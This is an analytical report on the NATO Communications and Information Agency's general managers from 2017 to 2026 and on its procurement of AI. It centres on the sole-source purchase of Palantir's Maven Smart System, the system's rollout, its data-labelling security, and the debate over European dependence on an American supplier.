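# The NATO Communications and Information Agency: its general managers and its purchases of artificial intelligence, 2017–2026

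## What the agency does, and Kevin Scheid's term (2012–2021)

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA, or the NCI Agency in older documents) buys, builds and runs the information technology that members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization share. Its staff, more than 3,000 civilians and soldiers by NCIA's own count, keep the alliance's networks running, defend them against intruders and supply the software that NATO's headquarters use to plan and direct operations. A civilian General Manager heads the agency. Kevin Scheid, Ludwig Decamps and Dylan Browne have held the post since 2017. Artificial intelligence was a small part of the agency's work under Scheid. In 2025 NCIA bought the alliance an AI platform, the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. Rules that NATO wrote in 2012 largely determine how much a General Manager decides in such a purchase.

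NCIA opened on 1 July 2012 as the communications part of a reform of NATO's 14 agencies, which sat in seven countries. The alliance's leaders had agreed to the reform two years earlier at their Lisbon summit. According to NATO (2022), NCIA absorbed five older bodies. They included an agency that provided communications services, the IT office of NATO headquarters, the management agency for the alliance's air command system, and the NATO Consultation, Command and Control Agency (NC3A), which handled procurement. Because of this merger, one organisation does work that a government might split between a purchasing office, an engineering laboratory and an IT department.

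NCIA is funded by its customers, which can be NATO headquarters, a military command, a member state or a group of member states. Under its charter (NATO, 2012), a customer pays the direct costs of what it orders plus a share of the overheads, and must agree to the charge beforehand. NCIA sets its rates so that planned income matches planned spending, which its *Annual Report 2025* calls "no-profit, no-loss". Member states can advance money for capital investment, but NCIA then has to recover it from customers. A General Manager therefore cannot start a large project unless someone else wants it and will pay for it.

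Much of the customers' money is common funding, which the member states pay jointly into NATO budgets for shared capabilities. In 2021, NATO approved about €402 million of investment work for NCIA to carry out, compared with €28 million for Germany (NATO, 2023).

### How a common-funded purchase works

A purchase starts with a military need. Under the charter, NATO's two strategic commands identify the requirements and set the priorities. Allied Command Operations (ACO) is responsible for all the alliance's military operations and has its headquarters, SHAPE, near Mons in Belgium. Allied Command Transformation, in Norfolk, Virginia, works on future capabilities. NCIA's engineers can study the options and advise the commands on what is feasible.

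Member states then decide on funding. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, agrees overall levels. For individual investments, the states work through an Investment Committee, to which NCIA sends project proposals. The committee can make NCIA the "host nation", NATO's term for the country or agency that carries out a project for everyone. In 2021, NCIA submitted a proposal for modernising obsolete IT, which the NCI Agency's *Annual Report 2021* ranks as the General Manager's top priority after operations.

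The states' committees also set NCIA's purchasing rules. The standard method is international competitive bidding, according to the agency's guide for companies. NCIA announces the coming competition, national delegations to NATO declare which of their companies are eligible, and the companies submit sealed bids. Only firms from the states that fund the requirement may take part. NCIA needs the states' consent for sole-source procurement, or buying from one named supplier without a competition.

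Once the money and method are settled, NCIA runs the competition, signs the contract and manages the supplier. In December 2020, for example, it awarded the French company Thales a contract for a mobile communications system called Firefly. The agency's magazine, *NITECH* (2021), describes eight deployable sets of equipment for the command posts of NATO's rapid-response force. When a supplier delivers a system, the military users check it against the original requirement, and the command accepts it or sends it back for more work. NCIA often then operates the system as a paid service.

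Jean-François Agneessens of NCIA's cyber security centre told the magazine that a programme typically took several years to approve and deliver. NATO's leaders knew the process was slow before Scheid arrived. NATO's *Improving the Governance Aspects of the Common Funded Capability Delivery Process* (2016) followed a critical review by the alliance's auditors of how it put capability packages together. In April 2017 independent experts writing for NATO (2017) proposed managing each capability through a life cycle with fixed stages and decision gates.

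The General Manager's powers lie mostly in the middle of the process. He or she directs the staff, prepares plans and proposals, carries out the procurement and answers for delivery. The General Manager signs contracts under delegated authority and may not commit a customer to pay more than it has agreed. He or she also answers directly to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the officer who leads ACO, for keeping communications running during operations.

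The General Manager answers to the Agency Supervisory Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Board picks the General Manager after consulting NATO's Secretary General, who confirms the choice by signing the employment contract. It also sets the General Manager's yearly objectives and approves the business plan, the financial plan and senior appointments. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The chair, ACO and the other main customers attend without decision-making power. The Board oversees how NCIA works but does not write the military requirement, and money for common-funded projects comes through the separate resource committees.

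### Kevin Scheid's career and programme

The NCI Agency (2016) announced that representatives of the then 28 member states had selected Scheid in November 2016 to succeed Koen Gijsbers, a retired major general. Scheid started on 1 July 2017 as the first American in the post. *DoD Vet Kevin Scheid Assumes Leadership of NATO's Network Security Arm* (Hoffman, 2017) gave the term as three years, but he served four.

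Scheid's background was more in budgets and management than in technology. In the NCI Agency's *Conversation with Kevin Scheid* (2017), he said he had spent 11 years at the White House budget office and a decade with the US intelligence community, and had been a team leader on the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. From 2006 to 2009 he was the Pentagon's deputy comptroller, one of its senior finance officials.

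Scheid had also worked at NC3A, a predecessor of NCIA, where he was simultaneously deputy general manager, chief operating officer and director of acquisition between 2009 and 2012. He recalled in Defense One's *Former Pentagon Money Man to Oversee Defense of NATO Computer Networks* that the agency, which then had about 900 staff, had to cut around 120 of them while NATO struggled to pay for projects it had already committed to.

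By 2017 states were raising their defence spending. The NCI Agency (2017) introduced Scheid as the man who would lead a €3 billion "technology and cyber refresh". He inherited that programme. Defense One reported that deals worth about that much were already in the works when he arrived, along with contracts of roughly €1 billion a year. The yearly figure looks high, since NCIA later reported that its contract awards first passed €1 billion in 2025. The €3 billion was planned work for customers, not a fund that Scheid could allocate as he liked.

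Scheid could decide how to run the agency. He gave himself 90 days for "deep dives" into finance, personnel, acquisition and management, and planned to review the major programmes afterwards. A small team of insiders and outsiders would examine the same questions independently. He wanted to work out a three-year strategy with the Board and keep it to only five pages. He also wanted more electronic bidding and closer ties with industry. He stressed cyber security more than any other technical field. AI did not come up in either interview.

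When the pandemic emptied NATO headquarters in March 2020, staff used whatever video and document tools they could find, many of which did not suit NATO's longer-term needs. That October, Scheid put Jean-Paul Massart in charge of replacing them with secure tools for the whole organisation.

### AI and data work before July 2021

Specialists below the general manager started NCIA's data science team. Ivana Ilic Mestric, one of its founders, joined in 2016, a year before Scheid, and told the NCI Agency (2022) that data science was not yet an established function there. The team began with data analysis, then took up machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) and later what it called AI. Giavid Valiyev, who came as an intern in 2017, still described the team in 2021 as small and newly formed. Neither mentions a decision by Scheid as its origin.

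The team delivered work that people used. After Trident Juncture 2018, NATO's largest exercise in more than a decade, it searched the emails, chat messages and documents for patterns so that NATO's lessons-learned centre could see what had gone well and badly. Valiyev's colleagues also retrained BERT, a Google language model trained on public text such as Wikipedia, after finding that it handled NATO's jargon and acronyms poorly. The retrained model was still being brought into use in June 2021, when Valiyev expected it to spread to different parts of NATO.

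The best-documented case is a trial on NATO's policy texts. The board that sets the alliance's policy on command systems and IT had accumulated more than 2,000 documents, some of which contradicted each other. Marcello Piraino, an engineer at NATO headquarters, led the manual effort that cut them to one policy with 12 annexes and about ten directives. Michael Street, NCIA's head of data science, then suggested using language-processing software to keep the smaller set consistent.

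The method was fairly simple. Piraino's team rewrote each statement in a plain subject-verb-complement form and removed very common words. The software gave each remaining word a number according to its relation to a chosen concept, so that every sentence became a list of numbers, or vector. It then compared two sentences, *a* and *b*, by the angle between their vectors:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

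A value close to 1 means a small angle and probably related content. The comparison revealed a link the experts had missed, between the policies on radio waveforms and software. The link made sense once they thought about it, because software generates the waveforms.

Piraino concluded that the trial had shown the policy set to be coherent, with no overlaps or contradictions. That seems too strong, because he also said that the software could not tell apart two statements that used similar words to mean different things, and a rule and its opposite can share nearly all their words. The software still could not predict whether a new policy statement repeats or contradicts an old one, which was the actual goal.

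The magazine's contributors differed, at least in tone, on how far NATO was already using AI against network intrusions. Detlef Nauck of the telecoms company BT wrote in an industry contribution that NATO's cyber centre was already detecting and countering intrusions thanks to AI. Agneessens, who led incident analysis at that centre, wrote more cautiously that his staff had started to build a data lake, a single store for many kinds of data, and were collecting material from cyber-defence exercises to train detection software. Once they had a record of normal traffic, AI could help to pick out oddities such as a web address that imitates a real company's. The work was part of a €70 million upgrade of NATO's information security running from 2020 to 2024. Agneessens's account deserves more weight because he was doing the work, and in his account the data collection was under way but much of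 the AI detection was still to come.

The shared store of imagery was a plan that SHAPE had developed with Allied Command Transformation and NCIA, according to Admiral Joachim Rühle, SHAPE's chief of staff. Member states would put pictures from satellites, drones and aircraft into a common data lake. Analysts at NATO's subordinate commands would then work on them with AI systems that took over repetitive tasks such as labelling. Rühle described almost all of this in the future tense. SHAPE's backing matters because a NATO purchase starts with a command stating a need.

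Other projects were experiments too. NCIA held a competition for software that could spot small drones, using radar and radio data from three days of test flights in the Netherlands in 2020. The agency said the competition was not part of any acquisition. NCIA also demonstrated a system in Kosovo that matched faces, fingerprints and irises against national databases. The project began in 2014, and approval to keep the system there as an operational prototype was still pending in mid-2021.

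The clearest example of NCIA's daily work comes from Afghanistan, where its analysts worked on periodic reviews of the mission, looking for instance at how attacks changed over time. NCIA also built dashboards that showed operational data as charts and maps to forces inside and outside the country. But David Jenkins, NCIA's former representative in Afghanistan, said the sifting of incoming reports was "not artificial intelligence but human intelligence". The obstacle, he said, was that the most important information sat on highly classified systems, and NATO had no AI platform that could work across those and the open internet fast enough.

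### What Scheid said about data

Scheid's main signed text on the subject, his foreword to the June 2021 issue, is about data. He called data a strategic resource that allied leaders use to understand a situation and make decisions. He wrote that NCIA stored the data, sent it over its networks, ran the applications that used it and protected it. As a measure of the protection work, he reported that the cyber centre monitored 20 terabytes of internet traffic and some 56 million web transactions in a single day, for more than 18,000 users.

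The foreword does not mention AI, although much of the rest of the issue does. Scheid said little about AI, and the ideas about it in the issue came from others. The plan for AI-assisted imagery was Rühle's. David van Weel, NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, described machine learning as an increasingly crucial advantage and announced an AI strategy for later that year. NCIA's legal adviser, Sujin Chan-Allen, explained that, in the meantime, the agency's data science came under general staff regulations, a code of conduct and guidance for privileged users of its systems.

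In the same foreword, Scheid said a central message to his successor would be to keep up NCIA's engagement with industry. Ludwig Decamps took over in the summer of 2021.

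## Ludwig Decamps and the purchase of Maven (2021–2025)

Ludwig Decamps, a Belgian former army officer, took over from Scheid as general manager on 30 June 2021. He had joined NCIA on 1 March 2017 as director of demand management and become full-time chief operating officer on 15 February 2018, according to NCIA's *New General Manager takes helm of NCI Agency* (2021). As chief operating officer, he ranked customers' requests and oversaw how the agency divided its people and money among them.

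Decamps spent much of his earlier career in intelligence and armaments. According to NCIA's *NCI Agency Biography*, he served with Belgian armoured units in Germany and then spent four years as executive assistant to the head of Belgium's military intelligence service. He moved to NATO headquarters, where he advised the Secretary General's private office from 2004 and later ran armaments programmes. One was meant to help member states gather and share intelligence and surveillance data. NATO later bought Maven partly for the same purpose.

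Decamps spoke about AI more often than Scheid had, though usually in general terms. Five months into the job, in *NATO 2030 and the NCI Agency* (2021), he mentioned AI only as a field in which the agency lent NATO its expertise. He was firmer on cyber security, which he called "no longer a support function" but a core part of everything NCIA delivered. In December 2022 he wrote in the NCI Agency's magazine that technologies such as AI brought opportunities but also risks, which NCIA had to understand and reduce. By 2025 he was telling a Belgian audience that AI was changing both attack and defence in cyberspace and that NATO was taking up AI-driven threat detection, according to the Cyber Security Coalition's *Ludwig Decamps on the evolving global cyber security landscape*. He did not propose an AI platform for military commanders in any of these statements.

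### Changes to how NCIA buys

Decamps was more involved in how the agency bought things. Luis Astorga, who chaired the Agency Supervisory Board, said in the NCI Agency's December 2022 magazine that its projects typically fixed the time, price and scope at the start. That suits buildings better than software, because software users often learn what they need only after trying an early version. Astorga wanted room for "agile" projects, in which a supplier delivers in short steps and adjusts as it goes, and wanted industry to carry a significant part of the technological risk.

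Some of the changes were meant to bring in more suppliers. A new Not-for-Profit Framework let NCIA work with universities and national defence laboratories. The agency introduced it in the year to November 2021, so the work may have begun under Scheid. By 2025 NCIA was holding workshops for 322 companies before competitions opened, about three times its 2024 level of engagement. In his farewell foreword to *NITECH14*, the last issue of NCIA's magazine, Decamps wrote that he had wanted to make it easier for smaller firms to work with the agency.

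NCIA also changed how it ran competitions. Its Joint Centre of Expertise began to describe the result it wanted instead of the technical design, and to set a fixed period for judging bids. NCIA reported that this cut evaluation from months to weeks and that the team supported more than €340 million of contracts in 2025. The agency also started to rent more of what it had once owned. It signed a €24 million contract for secure laptops as a managed service, and by the end of 2025 it had moved about 11,000 users to a public cloud, in which a commercial company provides computing from its own data centres. Decamps called the cloud move a cornerstone of his term.

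Decamps could not change the basic rules alone. NATO's revised procurement policy, which covers all common-funded purchases, took effect in July 2025, and the Agency Supervisory Board had to approve the directive that NCIA uses to apply it. The policy and the directive both came too late to explain the speed of the Maven purchase, which was complete by March 2025.

NCIA's contract awards grew quickly over the same years:

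| Year | Contracts awarded |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about €500 million |
| 2024 | €927 million |
| 2025 | €1.27 billion |

In his foreword, Decamps gave the 2021 figure and a rounded €1 billion for 2025, and attributed the increase to the new ways of working. The increase also came from member states spending more on defence, and some of the money was for Ukraine, where NCIA's counter-drone support alone had come to about €221 million since 2023. The totals measure what NCIA committed to pay, not how fast or how well suppliers delivered.

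### How NATO bought Maven

Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO) is a platform that brings military data together and applies AI to it. SHAPE initiated the purchase because it needed such a system for Allied Command Operations (ACO). The member states then agreed to a sole-source procurement from Palantir, according to a SHAPE representative cited in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025). NCIA and Palantir finalised the deal on 25 March 2025 and announced it on 14 April, when they expected ACO to start using the system within 30 days.

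The military command stated the need, the states waived the competition, and NCIA handled the contract. Decamps's visible part in the purchase was a statement in NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), where he said the agency was pleased to work with SHAPE and Palantir and promised "customized state-of-the-art AI capabilities". He may well have pushed for the purchase in private, but he did not have the authority to waive the competition.

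The announcement called the procurement one of the fastest in NATO's history, at six months "from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system". Counting back from the contract, SHAPE must have set out its requirement in about late September 2024. An analyst named Sylvia, quoted in *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) by the British defence think tank RUSI, called six months "insane by defence standards". Sylvia was comparing NATO's six months, which covered only procurement, with the years it usually takes to procure, certify and deploy software, by which time it is often out of date.

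NCIA later gave a longer figure in its account of 2025, putting the time from funding approval to operational status at 18 months. This is hard to reconcile with the six months if "operational status" means the interim capability that NCIA declared in December 2025, because the states would then have approved the money in about June 2024, before SHAPE had outlined the requirement. The figure fits better if NCIA was counting to full operational capability, due in May 2026, which would put the approval in about November 2024. Alternatively, the states may have funded a broader need first. Either way, 18 months is the more useful figure for anyone asking how soon NATO could have a system like this working, and it is still short for an agency whose programmes typically took several years.

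### Why there was no competition

SHAPE mainly argued that Maven already worked. Its representative told Rozouvan that the software was "active and proven across nine different NATO nations" and was contributing to real operations. This is a decent reason to buy it. If nine members already use it, NATO takes less technical risk and may find it easier to connect to their forces, with which it has to share data.

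A year later, Admiral Pierre Vandier, head of Allied Command Transformation, which was not the customer, gave a second reason. According to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*, he told POLITICO that NATO had picked an off-the-shelf product already in American use as the fastest way to meet an urgent need. He saw "no real competitor" that could deliver something similar quickly enough.

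Use in nine countries is evidence that Maven works, but NATO can learn little from it about whether another company could have done the job, perhaps more cheaply or on better terms. Buyers normally find that out by holding a competition. Vandier's claim is the stronger argument because it addresses this question, but it is one commander's judgement, made after the purchase, and it depends on how much time NATO thought it had. A rival that needed another year would fail Vandier's test but might still have been the better choice for a system that NATO expects to keep.

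NATO also did not formally compare Maven with other systems in the field. An official at Vandier's headquarters told Rozouvan in April 2025 that Maven would be demonstrated at that year's main interoperability exercise, but that for technical reasons the organisers would not officially test it alongside other systems.

Decamps said in 2022 that NCIA would continue to rely on international competitive bidding. NCIA reported that it sourced "nearly all" its requirements competitively in 2025, as in the previous three years. The Maven contract is consistent with that report, because "nearly all" allows for exceptions. NCIA gave neither the number of exceptions nor their value, so the statement could be true even if a few large direct awards made up much of its spending.

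### The undisclosed price

Neither NATO nor Palantir published the price. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* noted that the announcement left out the contract's value, and DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* reported that neither party commented on the terms.

Other governments have been more open about what they pay Palantir. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded the company a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five of its major commands, according to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. DefenseScoop put the contract's value at $480 million. The UK Ministry of Defence published a figure of £240.6 million for an agreement it signed in December 2025 for Palantir licences and support across British defence, and offered a redacted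 copy of the contract to anyone who asked. In November 2026 Poland agreed to pay about $300 million for five years of Maven, according to Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*.

None of these figures gives a reliable estimate of NATO's price. The British agreement is broader than Maven, the American one serves many more people than the roughly 1,000 users NCIA planned for, and a price per user would ignore the work of connecting and securing the system. But the figures make it harder to argue that a Palantir contract must be secret. The price also matters more when there has been no competition, because there are no rival bids to compare it with.

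### Which Maven NATO bought

The name causes some confusion because it first belonged to Project Maven, an American military programme launched in 2017. That programme used AI to recognise objects in hours of surveillance video, and it became controversial. Breaking Defense reported that the Maven Smart System grew out of it in 2021 as software that gathers information from many separate databases and lets staff search it in one place. A planner can use it to look up a friendly unit's supplies or data on a possible target.

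The image-recognition work continued separately, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the American body that analyses satellite and aerial imagery, now runs it under the Maven name. According to DefenseScoop, NATO warned against confusing that programme with its own purchase. NATO bought a version of the commercial platform and did not join an American intelligence programme. However, Palantir's software is also a component of the American agency's programme, and MSS NATO descends from the same project.

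### NCIA's other AI work

Maven was the largest AI step of Decamps's term, but NCIA also built and bought AI on a smaller scale. In January 2025 its specialists taught NATO staff and senior leaders two masterclasses on military uses of AI and how to use it responsibly (NCIA, 2025). That year the agency added AI functions to one of NATO's standard military applications for the first time, including an assistant for staff who plan operations. It also added AI functions to its tools for ballistic missile defence.

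NCIA also set up the Data and AI Centre of Excellence, a hub for such work across NATO, and the NATO Digital Foundry, a secure platform where companies, member states and NATO bodies can develop and test new technology together. The Foundry opened in The Hague in December 2025. Both were too new at the end of Decamps's term to have produced much. The planning assistant is the more substantial achievement because it put AI into software that NATO staff already used, although NCIA published no figures on its performance.

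In November 2025 NCIA gave another important contract to an American company. Google Cloud would supply a cloud service to the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, where NATO and Ukraine study the lessons of the war together. The service is "air-gapped", meaning that its equipment has no connection to the internet or to Google's wider network, so the centre can use Google's AI tools on classified data while keeping the data under its own control. Defence Online described the contract as worth several million dollars or more.

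Matthew Hodgson, who runs the communications company Element, told the same outlet that he doubted NATO could be truly sovereign while depending on one large American cloud provider. Hodgson has a commercial interest in the question because he sells an alternative based on open standards, but he has a point. Although an air gap makes it much harder for a supplier to cut off a service remotely, the customer still needs that supplier's updates, spare parts and expertise.

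### Industry as a "sixth domain"

Decamps's term ended on 12 December 2025 (NCIA, 2025). In an essay published that month in *NITECH14*, he took up the same problem and asked whether industry had become NATO's "sixth domain". NATO recognises five domains of military operations: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. He meant the idea as a way of looking at how far companies had become involved in the fighting itself, not as a new doctrine.

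He began with Ukraine, where soldiers and start-ups were working together to improve drones and battlefield software within weeks. He conceded that armies had always attacked industry, but bombing a factory used to take months to affect the front, while cutting a satellite link or disabling a data centre can affect an operation within hours. Much of this infrastructure is also privately owned. Commercial satellites kept Ukraine connected when other systems failed, and companies supplied AI tools that defence ministries would have needed years to field. Ukraine had also moved government data to commercial clouds before the invasion, so the data survived when government buildings were at risk.

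Decamps therefore warned that if armies depend on companies during a war, the companies gain influence over it. He wrote that dependence on a single provider "can create political leverage", and that a company could withdraw or restrict its service at a critical moment. He recalled a large cloud company that had described itself to officials as a "global patriot", and asked whose side such a company would take when its commercial interests conflicted with a country's security. He argued that governments could delegate tasks to industry but had to keep their authority.

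Decamps mostly proposed working more closely with companies. He said NATO should offer long partnerships, so that firms dare to invest, while keeping enough competition to make them innovate. It should bring industry experts into the teams that plan operations and use exercises to test plans that include commercial technology. It should also protect its supply chains and its control over data. Decamps expected these measures to reduce overdependence. Exercises could do so if they rehearsed the loss of a supplier, but putting a company's experts into planning teams might just as easily make that company harder to replace. He did not discuss the usual protections for a buyer, such as a second supplier or exit terms in the contract.

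The Maven purchase closely fits the essay's warning, although the essay does not mention Palantir. One company supplies the platform, ACO uses it for core military work, and the states chose that company without a competition. Breaking Defense reported that users can add analytical tools from other firms. That reduces the dependence on Palantir for individual tools, but the data those tools share still runs through Palantir's platform.

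Decamps's own argument about speed supports the purchase, since Maven is the kind of commercial AI that a public body would have needed years to build. Palantir also said in October 2026 that neither it nor the American government could switch the NATO system off (Seyfferth, 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*), which, if true, would limit their leverage over NATO. But this is a company's assurance about its own product, and it covers only a shutdown. A supplier can also put pressure on a customer through the price of a renewal or the pace of updates, and how well NATO is protected against this depends on contract terms that neither party has disclosed.

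Of Decamps's recommendations, the purchase falls furthest short of the one on competition. The states could still reintroduce competition when the contract comes up for renewal, if a credible alternative exists by then. The Dutch government has taken that approach with its own forces. It plans to use Palantir temporarily while putting its main effort into a European system built on open standards.

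## Maven in use: functions, rollout and the dispute over control (2025–2026)

How easily NATO could replace Palantir when the contract ends depends on how much of ACO's work runs on MSS NATO by then. Task Force Maven, a team at SHAPE that had eight members in mid-2026, is trying to move as much of that work there as possible. Colonel Arnel David of the US Army directs it. David and two colleagues wrote in Wavell Room's *Making NATO More Agile and Lethal* (2025) that members had spent about a year, often as volunteers, on the problems that led to the purchase. They called themselves "digital insurgents" but insisted that every step had followed NATO's established procedures.

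### How the system works

NATO's headquarters use separate systems for intelligence, targeting and running operations, and these often have different names and formats for the same things. MSS NATO connects these systems. David told a conference in Brussels that the team had linked 15 systems in less than a year, according to *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications.

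The platform is built around an "ontology", a shared model of the things a commander cares about and the relations between them. In Defence iQ's interview *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, David gave the example of a jet, which the model classes as an "air platform" with particular weapon systems. If one database lists the jet's base and another lists its missiles under a different name for the aircraft, the platform maps both records to one object. A planner can then find out which jets at a given base carry a certain missile with a single query. Without this mapping, someone has to search both databases and match the entries by hand.

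AI models query the same objects. David argued that they need the ontology because they understand structure, not meaning. This understates the ability of current language models, which can often work out that two differently worded entries describe the same aircraft. But a headquarters needs the same match every time, and a shared ontology helps with that.

The platform also records the "lineage" of each piece of data: where it came from, how it was processed, when it changed and which application changed it. An analyst who doubts an AI recommendation can use this record to check the reports behind it.

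The platform supports any AI model, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). SHAPE named the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta as suppliers and said more models would follow. It did not say what each model is used for.

NATO bought the system to combine intelligence, find targets, follow events on the battlefield and plan. David described AI for land forces as a "digital staff officer" that combines sensor, intelligence and supply data and offers a commander several courses of action, with the likely consequences of each. He also wrote in NCIA's magazine that the platform provides a "digital twin", a constantly updated simulation in which commanders can test decisions. In July 2026 The Times reported that NATO was using the system to track Russian troops and plan operations, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло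 систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026).

### An image that NATO may not use for targeting

Putting so much data in one place creates a security problem. Older systems mostly protect the network, so anyone who gets into it can see everything on it. MSS NATO uses data-centric security, which protects each piece of data with labels and rules that travel with it.

In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, gives the example of a member state that shares a commercial satellite image with NATO on the condition that nobody uses it for targeting. In an older system, the condition might be a line in an email that staff would have to remember. In MSS NATO, the restriction goes into the image's metadata, the descriptive data attached to the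 file, and encryption techniques bind the metadata to the image. When someone opens a targeting workflow, the software reads the restriction and leaves the image out of the results. An analyst working on something else could still see it if the state's conditions allow.

David has said that the system complies with two NATO standards, STANAG 4774 and STANAG 4778 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). The first sets a common format for confidentiality labels, and the second specifies how to attach them to data. Common standards matter because a label helps only if the receiving system can read it.

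Lubecke said that with the tag in place "you can't even make the mistake anymore", but this is true only of opening the restricted image in a targeting workflow. Someone could still forget the tag or choose the wrong one. An analyst could also look at the image for a permitted purpose, note the position of a radar and enter it as a new record. The restriction would then hold only if the software applied it to everything people derive from the image. The lineage record should make this possible, but NATO has not said publicly whether MSS NATO does it.

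### The rollout

ACO first used MSS in Steadfast Deterrence 2025, a command exercise held that May. NCIA reported that it had brought MSS into the exercise "within three weeks". That period must have started after the contract of 25 March, which came more than five weeks before the exercise. The exercise showed that staff could get the software running quickly, but David did not treat it as a serious trial.

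In July 2025, operators from SHAPE checked the system against ACO's requirements in user acceptance tests. NCIA reported that the system passed but did not publish the tasks or scores.

David called Steadfast Duel 2025 ACO's "first real test". The exercise trained NATO's joint force commands at Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk at the same time. To prepare, the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) in Stavanger, Norway, which directs NATO's largest exercises, trained more than 100 people that August, with one course for ordinary users and another for those who would build applications. NCIA later reported that the system had supported the exercise but did not say how well.

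The building contest in November was smaller. The organisers chose five teams from 31 staff proposals. The teams trained for a day, then had three days to build something useful with the platform's tools, according to NCIA (2025). A jury that included Decamps judged the results on military relevance, use of data, fit with the platform and how quickly NATO could turn them into prototypes. The winning application helped staff detect drones, sort the alerts and decide how to respond. The contest showed that soldiers and civilians could build on the platform with little training, but the criteria did not include the drone tool's accuracy.

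NCIA declared interim operational capability in December 2025. It gave only the month, so the declaration could have come before or after Decamps left on the 12th.

By March 2026 the software was running at SHAPE and at Joint Force Command Brunssum in the Netherlands, which has its own Maven task force. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of Joint Force Command Norfolk, said his command was due to start using it in April or May (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). More restrained than the task force, Morley said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding" what the system could do and needed to be careful about how it put data in and took data out.

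The Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, meanwhile, was using MSS to design exercises. A large exercise needs a long script of incidents, such as a cyberattack or a troop movement, to which the headquarters in training must respond. The centre built tools on MSS to automate part of this writing (Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). One of its data managers said the team could show users a working example within days and then learn from their reactions where AI helped and where the work needed "a human touch".

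Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the centre, said that Steadfast Deterrence 2026 tested this automated scripting and the responses of the simulated enemy. Both functions are useful, and mistakes in them do little harm. But they help the people who run an exercise, so their success is weak evidence that the system improves a commander's decisions in a war.

MSS NATO reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. Four days later Bart van Miert, NCIA's acting chief operating officer, confirmed in a letter to SHAPE that the system met all of ACO's requirements. Some news reports omitted the word "technical", but the declaration means only that NCIA delivered what ACO had specified. It does not measure the system's military effect. Nor does it mean that every headquarters had the system, since SHAPE said that further installation at its subordinate commands could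 now follow.

NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately granted full accreditation, which allows ACO to use the system on the classified network for real missions as well as exercises. The board assessed whether the system was secure enough for secret data. David expects the accreditation to let his team add software without repeating the whole approval process each time. That will speed up the work but also mean fewer outside checks on each change.

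NATO has published no accuracy results from any of these steps. No public figures show how often the system misidentifies a vehicle, how often its summaries omit something important, or whether a headquarters plans better with Maven than without it. It would be reasonable to keep some of this secret, but most public claims about the system's performance come from the people who bought it, run it or sell it.

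### Figures that do not fit together

NCIA planned for full capability to support "over 1,000 users" across ACO. After the June declaration, David told AFCEA that the system had more than 10,000 users. NCIA probably would not have written "over 1,000" if it had expected ten times that number. The higher figure may include everyone with an account, or people outside ACO. Neither NCIA nor David explained what counts as a user.

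David's figures for people who build applications are also inconsistent. In the Defence iQ interview, given before January 2026, he said NATO had already created "hundreds of builders". A few months later in Brussels, he said it would have hundreds by the end of the year.

The timing is more complicated. The dates that NATO has published, together with its six months from requirement to contract, give these intervals:

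| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (about late September 2024) | Contract (25 March 2025) | 6 months |
| Contract | Interim capability (December 2025) | 8 to 9 months |
| Contract | Full technical capability (22 June 2026) | just under 15 months |
| Requirement | Interim capability | 14 to 15 months |
| Requirement | Full technical capability | about 21 months |

None of these matches NCIA's 18 months from funding approval to "operational status". Counting back from full capability on 22 June 2026 would put the funding decision in late December 2024, during the purchase. But NCIA described the 18 months as already achieved while full capability was still to come, which suggests it meant the interim date. NCIA could settle the matter by publishing the date of the funding decision and defining "operational status".

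### The dispute over control

According to Breaking Defense, NATO announced the purchase while the United States and its European allies were arguing about tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. Critics have since asked whether ACO should depend on an American company for its main planning software.

David replies that NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system. He told AFCEA that the alliance owns the data, keeps it on its own servers in its own data centre and controls all software updates. Fiona Bradley of Palantir went further, saying that the alliance also owned the software. David has also complained of a misinformation campaign against the company.

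Some European governments remain unconvinced about Maven, at least for their own forces. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command ruled it out because it was "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database, according to Gray (2026), in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, answered in October that customers could run the software without any Palantir staff, and that any help they wanted would come from security-cleared citizens of their own country.

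France has been developing an alternative, an AI command system called Arcadia, which its army tested during a NATO exercise in 2026. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, questioned whether France should adopt Maven "blindly". France had also recently stopped using Palantir in its intelligence service, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a summary of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS.

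Dutch forces have used Palantir software on a small scale since 2010. In July 2026 the Dutch government was still evaluating Maven, and the House of Representatives had already called for an alternative within two years, preferably from European companies. Poland, by contrast, agreed its own Maven contract in November. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the contract covers all the country's armed services.

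These decisions concern national forces, and the same governments let the NATO purchase go ahead, so a French or German officer may use Maven at an ACO headquarters and a different system at home. David told Defence iQ that the rollout creates "a de facto standard" to which countries can connect their own systems. As more countries connect, this arrangement could become harder to maintain, because governments that have rejected Palantir will increasingly have to adapt their systems to its software.

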